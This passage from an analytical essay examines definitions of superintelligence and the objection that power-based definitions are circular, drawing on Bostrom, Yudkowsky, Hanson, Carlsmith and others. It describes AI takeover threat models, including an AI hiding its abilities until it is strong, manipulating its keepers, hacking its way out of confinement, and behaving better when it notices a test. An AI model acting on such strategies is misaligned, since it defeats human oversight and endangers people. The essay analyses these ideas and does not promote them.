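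Patel makes a point about a word and a prediction about AI, and a reader can accept one without the other. The prediction relies on comparisons between people, whose abilities differ much less than those of a person and a chimpanzee. In a professional basketball league, height may be a poor guide to who the best players are because almost everyone is already tall. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky made the same point about data on the market value of IQ, asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund. Bostrom's claim that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains is also about differences between species.

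Going further above the human level may not bring an equal gain. Noahpinion, an economics blog, suggests that people may already be close to the best possible performance in some areas. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when recommending a place for lunch, and AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending one. If winning people's trust is more like recommending lunch than like proving theorems, a far more intelligent AI might gain little power from being better at it. Nobody yet knows which it resembles more.

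The point about the word is harder to rebut, although Stalin is an imperfect example, because his career was a single run in a single environment and luck may have played a large part in it. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem of luck with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, and a player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player is answering "yes" every time, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in that round. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter do not want to call that person more intelligent, so their measure uses expected reward, which is what an agent's choices would bring on average.

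Averaging removes the effect of luck but not the effect of authority. Once Stalin was in charge, he could get a canal dug or a film made by ordering it. Authority, like money, helps with nearly any goal, so someone who has it is better able to reach goals in many domains. In 2008, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised this problem by asking what distinguished Yudkowsky's notion of intelligence from wealth and power.

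### Comparing agents with equal resources

Yudkowsky's answer was to account for resources. Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* points out that if Bill Gates gave you ten billion dollars, you could achieve far more of your goals but would be no more intelligent, so it divides an agent's optimization power by the resources the agent used. MIRI adopted the same working definition, which it admitted was imprecise. Natural selection gives another reason to count resources. It produced eyes and wings, but it took billions of years, and Yudkowsky thinks human engineers would do far better with that much time and as many experiments.

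Dividing optimization by the resources used doesn't really work, as Yudkowsky soon conceded. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing steps, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion steps. But 40 bits means hitting a target of about one in a trillion, while 80 bits means one in a trillion trillion, so the second mind is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky then used a simpler comparison, ranking one mind above another if it does better with the same resources.

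Chess players already compare each other this way. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, can beat you after giving up a rook, which is one way to understand the claim that he is smarter than you at chess. The more pieces he has to give up to make the game even, the bigger the gap. Andon Labs also compared AI-run shops on equal terms, since they all began with the same money and time.

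Comparing people from equal starting points accounts well for inherited advantages. A king who was born with an army gets no credit for it. The comparison makes less difference for Stalin, a Georgian cobbler's son who rose past rivals with better starts. If he would have done so in most reruns of history, he had a great deal of some ability, and it doesn't seem absurd to call part of it intelligence. The absurd conclusion that he was the most intelligent person who ever lived no longer follows, because most people never had a comparable chance to show what they could do.

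Intelligence is no longer a single number when it is measured relative to resources. If one agent does better with $1,000 and another does better with $1 million, neither ranks above the other. It is also hard to equate different kinds of resources, such as a fast computer and a friend in government. Economists would use market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that this relies on the judgment of investors, who may be foolish. Legg and Hutter reject resource limits as part of the definition. They point out that nobody would call a rat with human problem-solving abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

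Comparing agents from equal starting points also ignores differences in resources, which matter when assessing danger. AI systems and the people who might oppose them won't start with equal resources. A mediocre planner in control of a country's power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one on a disconnected laptop, even though the brilliant one would win every contest with equal resources.

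### Counting only the computation

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, repeated the idea in a debate published by AIhub. Under this definition, Stalin's secret police added to his ability to achieve goals but not to his intelligence, and someone who loses the use of their legs can reach fewer goals but is no less intelligent.

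Legg and Hutter's formula separates an agent from its resources, although their one-sentence definition doesn't make this clear. A post titled *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* objected that a billion dollars would increase anyone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A commenter replied that money belongs to the environment. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and only that rule stays the same from one environment to the next. The original poster answered that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person as much as intelligence does. The commenter agreed that the boundary is fuzzier for agents that are physically part of their world, but noted that an algorithm can't be physically strong.

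The reply arguably suits AI better than people. Part of a politician's charm is physical, such as a good voice or height, while a chatbot that wins someone's trust in a text conversation does it entirely by choosing words, which is computation. The skills Patel contrasts with intelligence would therefore count as intelligence in a chatbot, as long as they lie in what it writes and not in its company's reputation.

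The same post also distinguishes intelligence from money on the grounds that intelligence helps an agent both choose plans and carry them out, while money mainly helps with carrying them out. For example, someone who wants to do good but has a harmful plan may drop it if they become wiser, but may only do the harm faster if they become richer.

McCarthy's wording leaves open what it means to have a goal. Rich Sutton's answer, which he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a goal when it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanism. Matuschak's notes on Sutton's 2016 essay about the definition use the example of a thermostat, which a resident does best to think of as trying to keep the house warm and a repairer as a set of parts. If Sutton is right, whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer, which is a problem for anyone who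 wants an objective measure of how well it reaches its goals.

Defining intelligence by computation alone separates it from power, but then intelligence is not guaranteed to lead to power. An AI could have the best rule for choosing actions but have no useful actions available. Anyone who uses this definition and also believes that a very intelligent AI would become powerful has to support that belief with evidence.

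### Treating copies as one agent

Another reply is that power does come from groups, but an AI can be a group. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow. One reader, responding to Patel, imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI a thousand times more capable than people, all pursuing the same goals. The reader argued that people have to combine different talents to get anything large done, and that power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. A physicist may be bad at politics and a politician may not know what physics makes possible, but an AI could understand both, and its copies could cooperate without needing a leader everybody trusts.

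This reply uses Patel's own evidence against him. If intelligence makes countries successful even when it does little for individuals, then one chatbot's lack of authority is weak evidence of how well a population of AIs would do. The reply also brings the two views closer together, because a firm staffed by AI that beats its competitors through better planning, buying and design has outthought them, even though it used normal capitalist methods. The two sides still disagree about whether such firms would obey the law and serve their owners.

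The reader assumed that the copies would share goals and work together well. Copies of one model start out alike, but each has its own instructions and information. Two copies working for rival firms might compete as hard as the firms do. No definition can settle whether copies would cooperate against people's wishes, because that depends on how the systems behave.

Treating copies as one agent also conflicts with comparing agents on equal resources. Running a thousand copies takes roughly a thousand times as much computing power as running one. If computing power counts as a resource, most of the advantage of having a thousand copies comes from having more resources, and a fair comparison would remove it. If the copies count as part of the agent, a company can make its AI more intelligent by renting more computers, and it is hard to explain why a government doesn't also become more intelligent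 by hiring more staff. Bostrom did not count a company as an intellect. A thousand copies of one AI are more alike than a company's employees, but they are still many workers, and how much they can do depends on how many someone can afford to run.

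## Defining superintelligence as AI that could overpower humanity

Power-based definitions count an AI as superintelligent if it could take control of the world despite human resistance, whether or not it ever tries to. These definitions don't compare minds, because whether a thousand copies of an AI are one intellect or a large workforce would make little difference to people the copies had overpowered.

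### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of this approach goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book, although Bostrom defined superintelligence by cognitive performance and argued separately that such a machine would probably be very powerful. In the extreme case, a project racing to build superintelligence, such as a company or government program, would gain what he called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He added that the AI itself could hold this power and use it against the project that built it.

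Bostrom's historical comparison is the United States after 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It may have had a decisive military advantage until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and for some time afterwards. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favored launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, a plan Stalin rejected. A country can therefore have such an advantage and not use it. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less restrained, partly because a single AI wouldn't face the risk, common to human plotters, that some of the group will turn on the rest. The definition doesn't depend on whether he is right, because it only concerns what an AI could do.

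The advantage also depends on how far behind the rivals are. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A rival project starts six months later. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, three months before the rival's AI can do most of the work of improving itself, and could use that time to disable the rival permanently. If the same progress took decades, several projects would probably advance together and none would get far enough ahead to dominate.

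*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the idea to international competition. It assumes that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, which is a common reason for wanting to build it first. It argues that, on this assumption, a race is self-defeating because it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. In a war, the power may belong to a government with an obedient AI, whereas if control is lost, it belongs to the AI. A power-based definition has to specify whose power it means, since a system could make its owner unbeatable without being able to do anything on its own.

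### Six skills that matter in a struggle for control

Bostrom listed six skills that would help an AI gain control, because he did not think test scores could show what a superintelligence would be able to do. A future AI with an IQ of 6,455, for example, might only have a collection of programs for answering intelligence-test questions.

| Skill | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | Make itself smarter and acquire the other skills |
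| Strategy | Reach distant goals despite intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit helpers, sway governments, talk its keepers into releasing it |
| Hacking | Escape confinement, steal money and computing power, seize infrastructure |
| Technology research | Develop weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

An AI that is extremely good at one of these has what Bostrom calls a "superpower". To have the technology research superpower, for example, an AI must be substantially better at research than the rest of civilization combined. Outdoing every individual engineer is not enough, and at most one agent can have this superpower at a time.

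An AI wouldn't need all six to begin with. One that was good enough at designing AI could give itself the others, and one that was good enough at strategy could get its developers to add them. Bostrom also considers a specialized AI that designs revolutionary molecular machines but can do little else. He doubts that it could achieve much, because real engineering involves dealing with unexpected faults, finding materials and working out what the customer meant.

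In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, hides its abilities while it gathers resources, and acts openly once it no longer needs secrecy. In one version, which he takes from Yudkowsky, the AI starts by emailing DNA designs to laboratories that make proteins to order. It then gets someone to mix the vials they send, either by paying or by tricking them. The mixture forms a primitive machine that builds better machines, and eventually advanced nanotechnology. Nobody has shown that this would work, and Bostrom warns against dwelling on the details. A critic can reject the story and still accept a power-based definition, because the definition doesn't specify a route. But if every route anyone can describe in detail turns out to be blocked, there is less reason to expect any AI to meet the definition.

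### "Overwhelming" and "moderate" superintelligence

People who worried about AI takeover used to say "superintelligence" and expect others to understand that they meant an AI humanity could not resist. The word has since become looser, and some people now apply it to systems that are superb at certain coding tasks but lose focus on long ones. One writer on AI risk stopped defending the plain word and proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" instead. The writer reasoned that people need to discuss many kinds of AI and will use a short, catchy word for whichever they have in mind, so a term with an exact meaning should be too clumsy for casual use. The existing term "transformative AI" was no substitute, because it covers any AI powerful enough to change society radically.

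An overwhelming superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humanity as a whole. To resist one, people would have to raise their own intelligence by a similar amount or already have powerful AI they could trust to guard the world. The person who proposed the term feared such an AI because it could out-plan humanity and because it would push any slight mismatch between its aims and people's to an extreme.

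A moderate superintelligence, by contrast, is smarter than any individual human but not smarter than all of humanity combined. The proposer thought people could build one without everyone dying, but worried about companies running many of them. Each might be harmless alone, but together they could build a successor capable of overpowering humanity, or gradually take more power while remaining useful.

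One critic thought that copies that can coordinate should count as one AI. Ten thousand moderate systems might then amount to an overwhelming one, which makes the line between moderate and overwhelming systems hard to draw. Humanity also rarely acts as a whole. If people managed to use only a tenth of their combined strength, an AI could beat them while being far less capable than all of humanity.

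The word "superintelligence" does not separate the moderate kind from the overwhelming kind, because Bostrom's definition leaves open whether the machine has to surpass individuals or humanity. Some readers still saw no need for a new term. They pointed out, correctly, that the standard definitions already require an AI to be far above people in nearly every field, and that nobody calls a calculator superintelligent. An objection that is harder to answer is that "overwhelming" sounds like a degree of intelligence, but whether an AI overwhelms people also depends on their defenses. The proposer accepted this and considered it an advantage, because it is a reminder that people can avoid the danger either by not building such an AI or by making civilization sturdier.

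### Takeover-capable AI

The rival term "takeover-capable AI" means AI that could, in its actual circumstances, gain lasting control over humanity if it tried. The definition does not mention superior intellect. People who prefer the term point out that conquerors have repeatedly seized large parts of the world though they were smarter than their opponents in only a few ways.

AIs could also overpower humanity through sheer numbers, without being smarter than people. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines an AI that is only about as capable as a person working remotely. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that its developer could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred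 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers. If people tried to switch them off, the copies could recruit human allies to provide servers elsewhere.

The estimate would fall if each copy needed a lot of computing power to do its work. Cold Takes also assumes that the copies want to defeat humanity and cooperate to do it, leaving the reasons for another time. But the essay gives a good argument against making superior intellect part of the definition, which is that an army of that size would be frightening even if none of its members was a genius.

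The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), applies Bostrom's phrase to groups as well as single systems. He takes a decisive strategic advantage to mean, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and separates four cases:

- One AI could take over without help from other AIs.
- Several AIs could take over together, and are able to coordinate.
- Several AIs would disempower humanity without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
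- The same would happen even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks the world can and should avoid the first case by making sure that no single AI gets too far ahead. The second case is harder to avoid. People may need AI to defend them against AI hackers, and the defenders and hackers might together be strong enough to win. Preventing AIs from communicating in secret could help, but not against AIs that seek power independently. If two AIs escape their companies' control six months apart, people may have time to deal with one before the other becomes a problem, but they have much less chance if the escapes are days apart. If "superintelligence" covers only an AI that could win alone, humanity could lose control of the world to AI without anyone having built one.

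"Could take over" is also hard to define precisely. Under one proposal, an AI is takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. A critic replied that this test depends too heavily on the absence of rivals. If a leading company were guaranteed that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it could keep building stronger systems unopposed, so its current, much weaker AI might already qualify. One fix is to require that the AI itself ends up in charge. Another proposal sets the threshold at the point where plausible action by governments and companies over a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a takeover. Warnings become much less useful at that point, but people would still disagree about which actions are plausible.

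### AI that could build an uncontrollable successor

The definition of overwhelming superintelligence also covered, in parentheses, AI that might quickly make itself overwhelming. One critic thought this case deserved more than a parenthesis, because people could still intervene. A moderately superintelligent AI might need months or years, and a great deal of computing power, to develop an uncontrollable successor. Its developer could deny it the computing power, inspect its research or shut the project down, none of which would help much once the successor existed.

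Calling both systems takeover-capable hides this difference. But if only the successor counts as superintelligent, the last good opportunity to act may come before any system meets the definition. An AI planning a successor would also have to ensure that the successor shared its goals, which is much the same problem that people have with AI. It might hold back for that reason, though it would be unwise to count on that.

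### Why define superintelligence by power?

The best reason to define superintelligence as AI that could overpower humanity is that this is what people who warn about it fear. Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. People can clear the gorillas' forest and the gorillas cannot prevent it, which matters more to them than how people would score on an exam. A definition by power describes that relationship directly, whereas a definition by intelligence needs a further argument that greater intelligence would bring such power. Critics reply that skipping this argument makes superintelligence dangerous by definition.

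A power-based definition also doesn't need replacing when a model such as GPT-6 Astra saturates a very hard benchmark. The ability needed to meet the definition can change if people strengthen or neglect their defenses, but not because a developer has trained a model on questions like the benchmark's.

An AI also does not have to be good at everything to count as superintelligent under a definition by power. A theorem-prover that cannot run a shop might fail Bostrom's original definition for years, even if it had learned to break into military networks and design weapons. Bostrom's wording also left open whom the AI must surpass and by how much. Under a definition by power, it must surpass everyone who would resist it, taken together, by enough to win.

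### The direct test is the catastrophe

The only direct way to find out whether an AI could overpower humanity is for it to try. If it succeeds, people learn the answer too late to act on it. If it fails, they learn only that one plan did not work, though a better plan might have. If the AI never tries, it may be too weak, content with its position, or waiting for a better moment. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI pretends to be weaker and more docile than it is.

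Carlsmith argues that being unable to learn from a failure isn't alarming in itself. Someone whose first sip from a bottle of water contained a deadly poison couldn't learn from the mistake, but people drink bottled water anyway because poison is so unlikely. People have also got difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practicing where mistakes did less harm. They could similarly learn from catching weaker AIs in failed takeover attempts. The comparison with the moon landing is only partly reassuring, because an AI, unlike a spacecraft, might behave better when it notices that it is being tested.

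An AI considering a takeover might be as unsure of winning as a country considering a nuclear first strike. In Rodriguez's interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, the guests point out that a country cannot rehearse a first strike on the real target, which makes it nearly impossible to be confident of success. They think even a 95% effective strike would not be enough, because it would leave a country that had 400 warheads with 20. Uncertainty about winning could deter the AI, although Bostrom thinks an AI might accept gambles that people would refuse.

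Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of hacking or weapons design, and judge what the results would mean in a real conflict. This makes the definition hard to use in forecasting, because two people who predict different arrival dates for an AI that could overpower humanity may still disagree, after both dates have passed, about whether it has arrived.

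## The objection that the definition is circular

Defining superintelligence as AI that could overpower humanity makes it hard to tell whether a given AI qualifies. Critics also have a more basic complaint, which is that the definition is circular, meaning that it contains the very thing people later use it to prove. Consider this argument:

1. A superintelligence is an AI able to overpower humanity.
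2. AI companies are building superintelligence.
3. So AI companies are building something able to overpower humanity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but line 1 only states how the speaker will use a word, so it adds no information about AI. If we replace "superintelligence" in line 2 with its definition, line 2 becomes "AI companies are building an AI able to overpower humanity", which is the conclusion. Anyone who doubts the conclusion therefore has the same reason to doubt line 2.

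Line 2 needs more support than companies' statements that they want to build superintelligence and their models' improving test results. A company that uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at cognitive tasks has not said that it is building something able to overpower humanity. "Are building" is also ambiguous, because it can mean only that companies are trying, as alchemists tried and failed to make gold.

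Bostrom's definition, which is based on cognitive performance, would make line 2 easier to support, but line 3 would then follow only if we added the factual claim that AI far better than people at cognitive tasks could overpower humanity. A definition by power still depends on that claim but includes it in line 2, where readers may not notice it.

People who call the definition circular may have any of four complaints in mind:

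- It makes the danger true by definition.
- "It won because it was intelligent" explains nothing.
- Nobody can confirm that an AI is superintelligent until it has won.
- The word shifts between "good at cognitive tasks" and "able to get its way".

### Danger by definition

A stipulated definition cannot be false, so nobody can refute line 1. It is also legitimate to define a thing by the harm it can do. Poisons are harmful by definition, and the word "poison" is still useful because whether a particular mushroom is poisonous is a factual question. The mistake would be to argue that a mushroom must be harmful because someone has decided to call it a poison.

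The economist Robin Hanson made fun of this kind of reasoning in 2011. He imagined somebody discovering the basics of a theory of "betterness" and using it to become healthier, richer and more attractive, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds, the person is good enough at business, politics or war to own or conquer the world, so it is very important that the discoverer be nice.

Hanson thought that people who feared an "intelligence explosion" were using "intelligence" to mean roughly "betterness", or at least mental betterness. If "more intelligent" means better at whatever matters, then of course a vastly more intelligent machine will prevail. But this leaves open whether a machine can get better at everything at once. Hanson thought improving everything at once was very hard, except when something is holding back all of a mind's abilities, as when a drugged person sobers up.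 An intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and most theories about how to improve abilities help with only a few.

One commenter called the comparison ridiculous because no single mechanism makes both a better cup of tea and a better car, whereas many kinds of intelligent behavior might share one. Another pointed out that programmers could improve an AI without a grand theory, by making a change, checking whether the AI runs mazes better, and keeping whatever helps. These replies are good because they address how minds and machines work, which the definition of "intelligence" cannot settle.

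Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book. He took intelligence to be the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, and found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all of them. But he doubted there would be a "local explosion", in which a machine built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources within weeks goes from usually losing to a single person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world.

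To do this, the project would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. But its rivals are also trying to innovate, and if better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps them too. The project could keep its inventions secret, but then it could not sell them to pay for its growth. Hanson also thought a broadly capable system needs thousands of good parts. A much better system would need much better parts, and he thought making them would be too much even for an effort the size of the Manhattan Project.

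He compared believers in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. Because the word is a single noun and sounds like a single object, this person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square while everyone bows. Real industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

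Hanson's guess that software might take centuries to rival human abilities has aged badly, since AI systems were doing original mathematics about a decade later. One reader also objected that large changes often come from asking a new question, without any new parts. Ignaz Semmelweis saved hospital patients by realizing that doctors should wash their hands, and Malcom McLean changed world trade by treating the box, rather than the cargo inside it, as the thing to ship. These examples show that one idea can matter enormously, but they are weaker evidence that one project could stay ahead of the world, because other hospitals and shipping lines could copy these ideas.

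Hanson accused Bostrom of assuming an intelligence explosion without arguing for it, which is different from making it true by definition. James Fodor's five-part critique of Bostrom's book lays out the book's argument as a series of premises, in which power appears only as a prediction that could be wrong. The circularity objection does apply to anyone who turns that prediction into a definition and then uses the definition as evidence.

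### When the word changes its meaning

Fodor thinks Bostrom made a different mistake, which was to use "intelligence" in three senses:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do
- a quantity on a single scale, like an IQ score
- skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end

Bostrom's argument that an AI would rapidly improve itself uses "intelligence" in two senses. Like Good, he reasons that a machine better than people at all cognitive tasks would also be better at building AI, which treats intelligence as a wide range of abilities. He then reasons that the more intelligence the machine has, the faster its intelligence will grow, which treats intelligence as a single quantity. If intelligence is really a collection of separate abilities, there may be no single quantity that grows in this way.

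The same thing happens with the machine's goals. Bostrom argues that a very intelligent AI could have an absurd final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Fodor finds this believable for a machine that is good only at planning, but extremely unlikely for one that can do everything people do with their minds, including pondering moral dilemmas and criticizing its own desires. He rated how plausible each step is under each meaning, and admitted the ratings were vague and subjective.

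| Step in the argument | Human range of abilities | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six of Bostrom's superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No single meaning makes every step likely, which Fodor considers fatal to the argument. But some of his ratings are doubtful. A reader pointed out that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have had terrible aims. Fodor answered that the case for runaway growth is much weaker if there are several separate quantities. His rating of "highly likely" for the superpowers also seems too generous to Bostrom. The technology research superpower requires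 a machine to be a match for the rest of civilization combined, and a machine that beats every individual researcher could still fall short of that.

Someone defending Bostrom could choose one meaning, probably the wide range of abilities, and argue for each step separately. That would take more work, but it would answer the charge of switching meanings.

The writer Magnus Vinding is more concerned with the switch from being clever to achieving one's goals. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist. Naam's example was the chip company Intel, where people and computers together design chips that no person could design unaided. Faster chips make the computers Intel uses for design more powerful, so Intel improves itself. But it has not pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, and Naam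 noted that its growth had slowed as it got larger. If "superintelligence" just means something much better than one person at achieving goals, it is already familiar and not obviously alarming.

Vinding raises this objection to an essay by Lukas Gloor, who adopted Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and then wrote that the most ambitious AI researchers were working to build this kind of intelligence. Vinding replied that they were not, because our ability to achieve goals depends on steam engines and solar panels as well as on thinking. The whole economy works on improving those, while AI researchers work only on artificial cognitive abilities. The researchers are clearly building something, but it may not be what the definition describes.

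Vinding points out that if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People might improve their machines more quickly, but many machines already have 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals can still insist that greater intelligence increases every ability. Vinding compares this to a "motte and bailey" argument, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one.

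The limits on efficiency are more relevant to economic growth than to power. An army can gain power by capturing its enemy's trucks, without building better engines. Vinding answers that so many people run modern technology together that it is extremely difficult to imagine one agent taking control of it. That may be right, but it is a separate argument that physics does not settle.

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding goes further and denies that intelligence is a special thing rather than a large collection of mental tools. On this view, an IQ score is like a country's GDP, a single number that predicts a great deal but depends on countless things. Nobody expects GDP to explode when it reaches a certain level. Vinding also doubts that the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately, would have been a good choice to take over the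 world. Like Patel, Vinding thinks politicians such as Putin or Trump would be better models, and asks which cognitive abilities matter most for that task. This is a better question than whether the AI is "more intelligent", because the answer could be a list of abilities to test.

The change of meaning can happen within a few lines. *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as a mind "much more intelligent than any human", then quotes Shane Legg's belief that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power". A prediction can legitimately follow a definition, but a reader who remembers the two as one idea will have accepted the prediction without hearing an argument for it.

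### Does "intelligent" explain anything?

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a blogger called XiXiDu complained that people offer "intelligence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. XiXiDu suggested deleting the word from a sentence to see what is lost. If someone predicts that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world, we learn just as much from the prediction that it will invent nanotechnology and take over the world. XiXiDu also suggested replacing "intelligence" with "magic". An AI that uses superhuman magic to get hold of robots over the internet sounds silly, but XiXiDu thought the original sentence was no more informative about how the AI would do it.

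A commenter called Yvain replied that "fast" does explain why a cheetah wins a race, because it rules out a head start or a lack of effort by the other animals. Similarly, if General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, he did not win them through luck, larger numbers or better weapons. We could go on to explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles and the general's intelligence by his brain, but the first explanations are useful even without that detail.

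Another commenter noticed that deleting the word "intelligence" works only when the sentence already gives the method. Suppose someone predicts that an AI will use its intelligence to take over in a way that nobody can foresee. Most actions that nobody can foresee would not lead to a takeover, so something has to explain how the AI finds one that does, and "intelligence" is a name for it.

XiXiDu's *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’* argues that we cannot use a concept this vague to estimate how likely an AI is to have an advantage or how big the advantage would be. XiXiDu compared using the concept to the way *Star Trek* writers put the word "tech" into a script whenever they needed to resolve a plot, and left consultants to fill in the rest.

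Yvain is right that the word can explain something, and XiXiDu is right that it doesn't measure much. We can time a cheetah and its rivals separately, then predict which will win a race and by how much. Chess ratings allow similar predictions about chess, but we have no such number for a contest between an AI and humanity.

The cheetah comparison also doesn't help defend a definition of superintelligence based on power. On that definition, "the AI overpowered humanity because it was superintelligent" means that it overpowered humanity because it was able to. Like saying that the cheetah won because it was able to win, this rules out little besides a fluke.

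Yvain's evidence for a large advantage came from minds less capable than an adult human's. A dog would make a terrible general even if someone read it Clausewitz's *On War*, and a chimpanzee or a five-year-old would be little better. Yvain saw no reason why the pattern should stop at an IQ of about 100, but a commenter suggested one. Perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, so a person with a complete list of the right moves could draw against any opponent, however intelligent. If dealing with the world is like that, more intelligence stops helping beyond some point. A conflict in which both sides can hide their plans and invent new weapons seems much less like checkers, but nobody knows whether such a point exists or where it would be.

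### Skill, luck and finding out afterwards

The same commenter asked Yvain to imagine a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row and decides he is a genius. An ordinary general has a one in two chance of winning each battle, and so a one in sixteen chance of winning all four. Among sixteen such generals, we should expect about one to win all four by luck.

Yvain put the chance that the general was skilled at 93%, assuming that skill and luck were equally likely beforehand. If a skilled general always wins, the exact figure is 16 in 17, or about 94%. But the figure depends heavily on the starting assumption. If only one general in a hundred is that skilled, the same four victories raise the chance to only about 14%. Investment companies profit from people who overlook this. They start many funds, quietly close the bad ones, and advertise the record of the ones that remain.

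Yvain's better suggestion was to look for evidence outside the battles, such as the general's grades at West Point, his skill at war games, and what other generals thought of his tactics. Another commenter recommended writing down detailed predictions in advance, because it takes much more luck to fulfill them than to come up with a convincing story afterwards.

Outside evidence is even more important for a definition by power, because a successful takeover would come too late to be a useful test. The definition still has meaning without that test, just as a bridge has a maximum load even if no truck heavy enough to break it ever crosses. But engineers can estimate that load from the design and from tests of the steel, and people who use a definition by power need a similar way to estimate an AI system's power.

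### Does the label matter?

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to worry too much about definitions. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on their book's website, they note that people have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains accounts for this, whether or not anyone can define it. They also say that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. In the same way, if machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and boiled the oceans with waste heat, people would die however they defined "intelligence".

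Defining superintelligence by power is a good answer to one common objection. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* attacks the case for alarm partly on the grounds that it assumes we can objectively measure intelligence and compare it between people and machines. But people could lose a conflict with machines without anyone having measured either side's intelligence, just as armies lost wars long before IQ tests existed.

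The forest fire analogy is less helpful against the charge that superintelligence is dangerous by definition. We know from many past fires that forest fires burn people, but the two sides disagree about whether AI could do anything similar.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the danger in separate chapters rather than inferring it from their definition. They claim that superintelligent machines would pursue goals of their own, that people would not have intended those goals, that the machines would achieve them better by taking resources people need to survive, and that the machines could build their own infrastructure. A skeptic can reject any of these claims without disputing the definition.

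### Survival of the fittest

Biologists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about evolution. Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory of natural selection as the survival of the fittest. But if we define the fittest organisms as the ones that leave the most offspring, we seem to learn from the theory only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. The philosophers Pence and Ramsey describe this as reducing the theory to "the survival of those that survive".

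Some biologists invited the charge of circularity by defining fitness this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". Although the problem seems obvious, *The tautology problem* (2009) found that the charge apparently started only around 1958, the theory's centenary.

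In the late 1970s, several philosophers proposed that fitness is a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is also a disposition, and a fragile glass may never break. Similarly, a fit animal tends to leave many offspring, but lightning may kill it before it has any. An organism's fitness therefore differs from the number of offspring it actually has, and can help explain that number.

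Biologists can also study the causes of fitness separately, for example by testing how well a dark moth hides from birds on sooty bark before they count its offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the charge of tautology rests on a mistaken demand that we always define an explanatory property without mentioning its causes or effects. We define "magnetic" partly by the attraction of iron, yet magnetism still explains why iron filings move, because it depends on the molecular structure of the metal.

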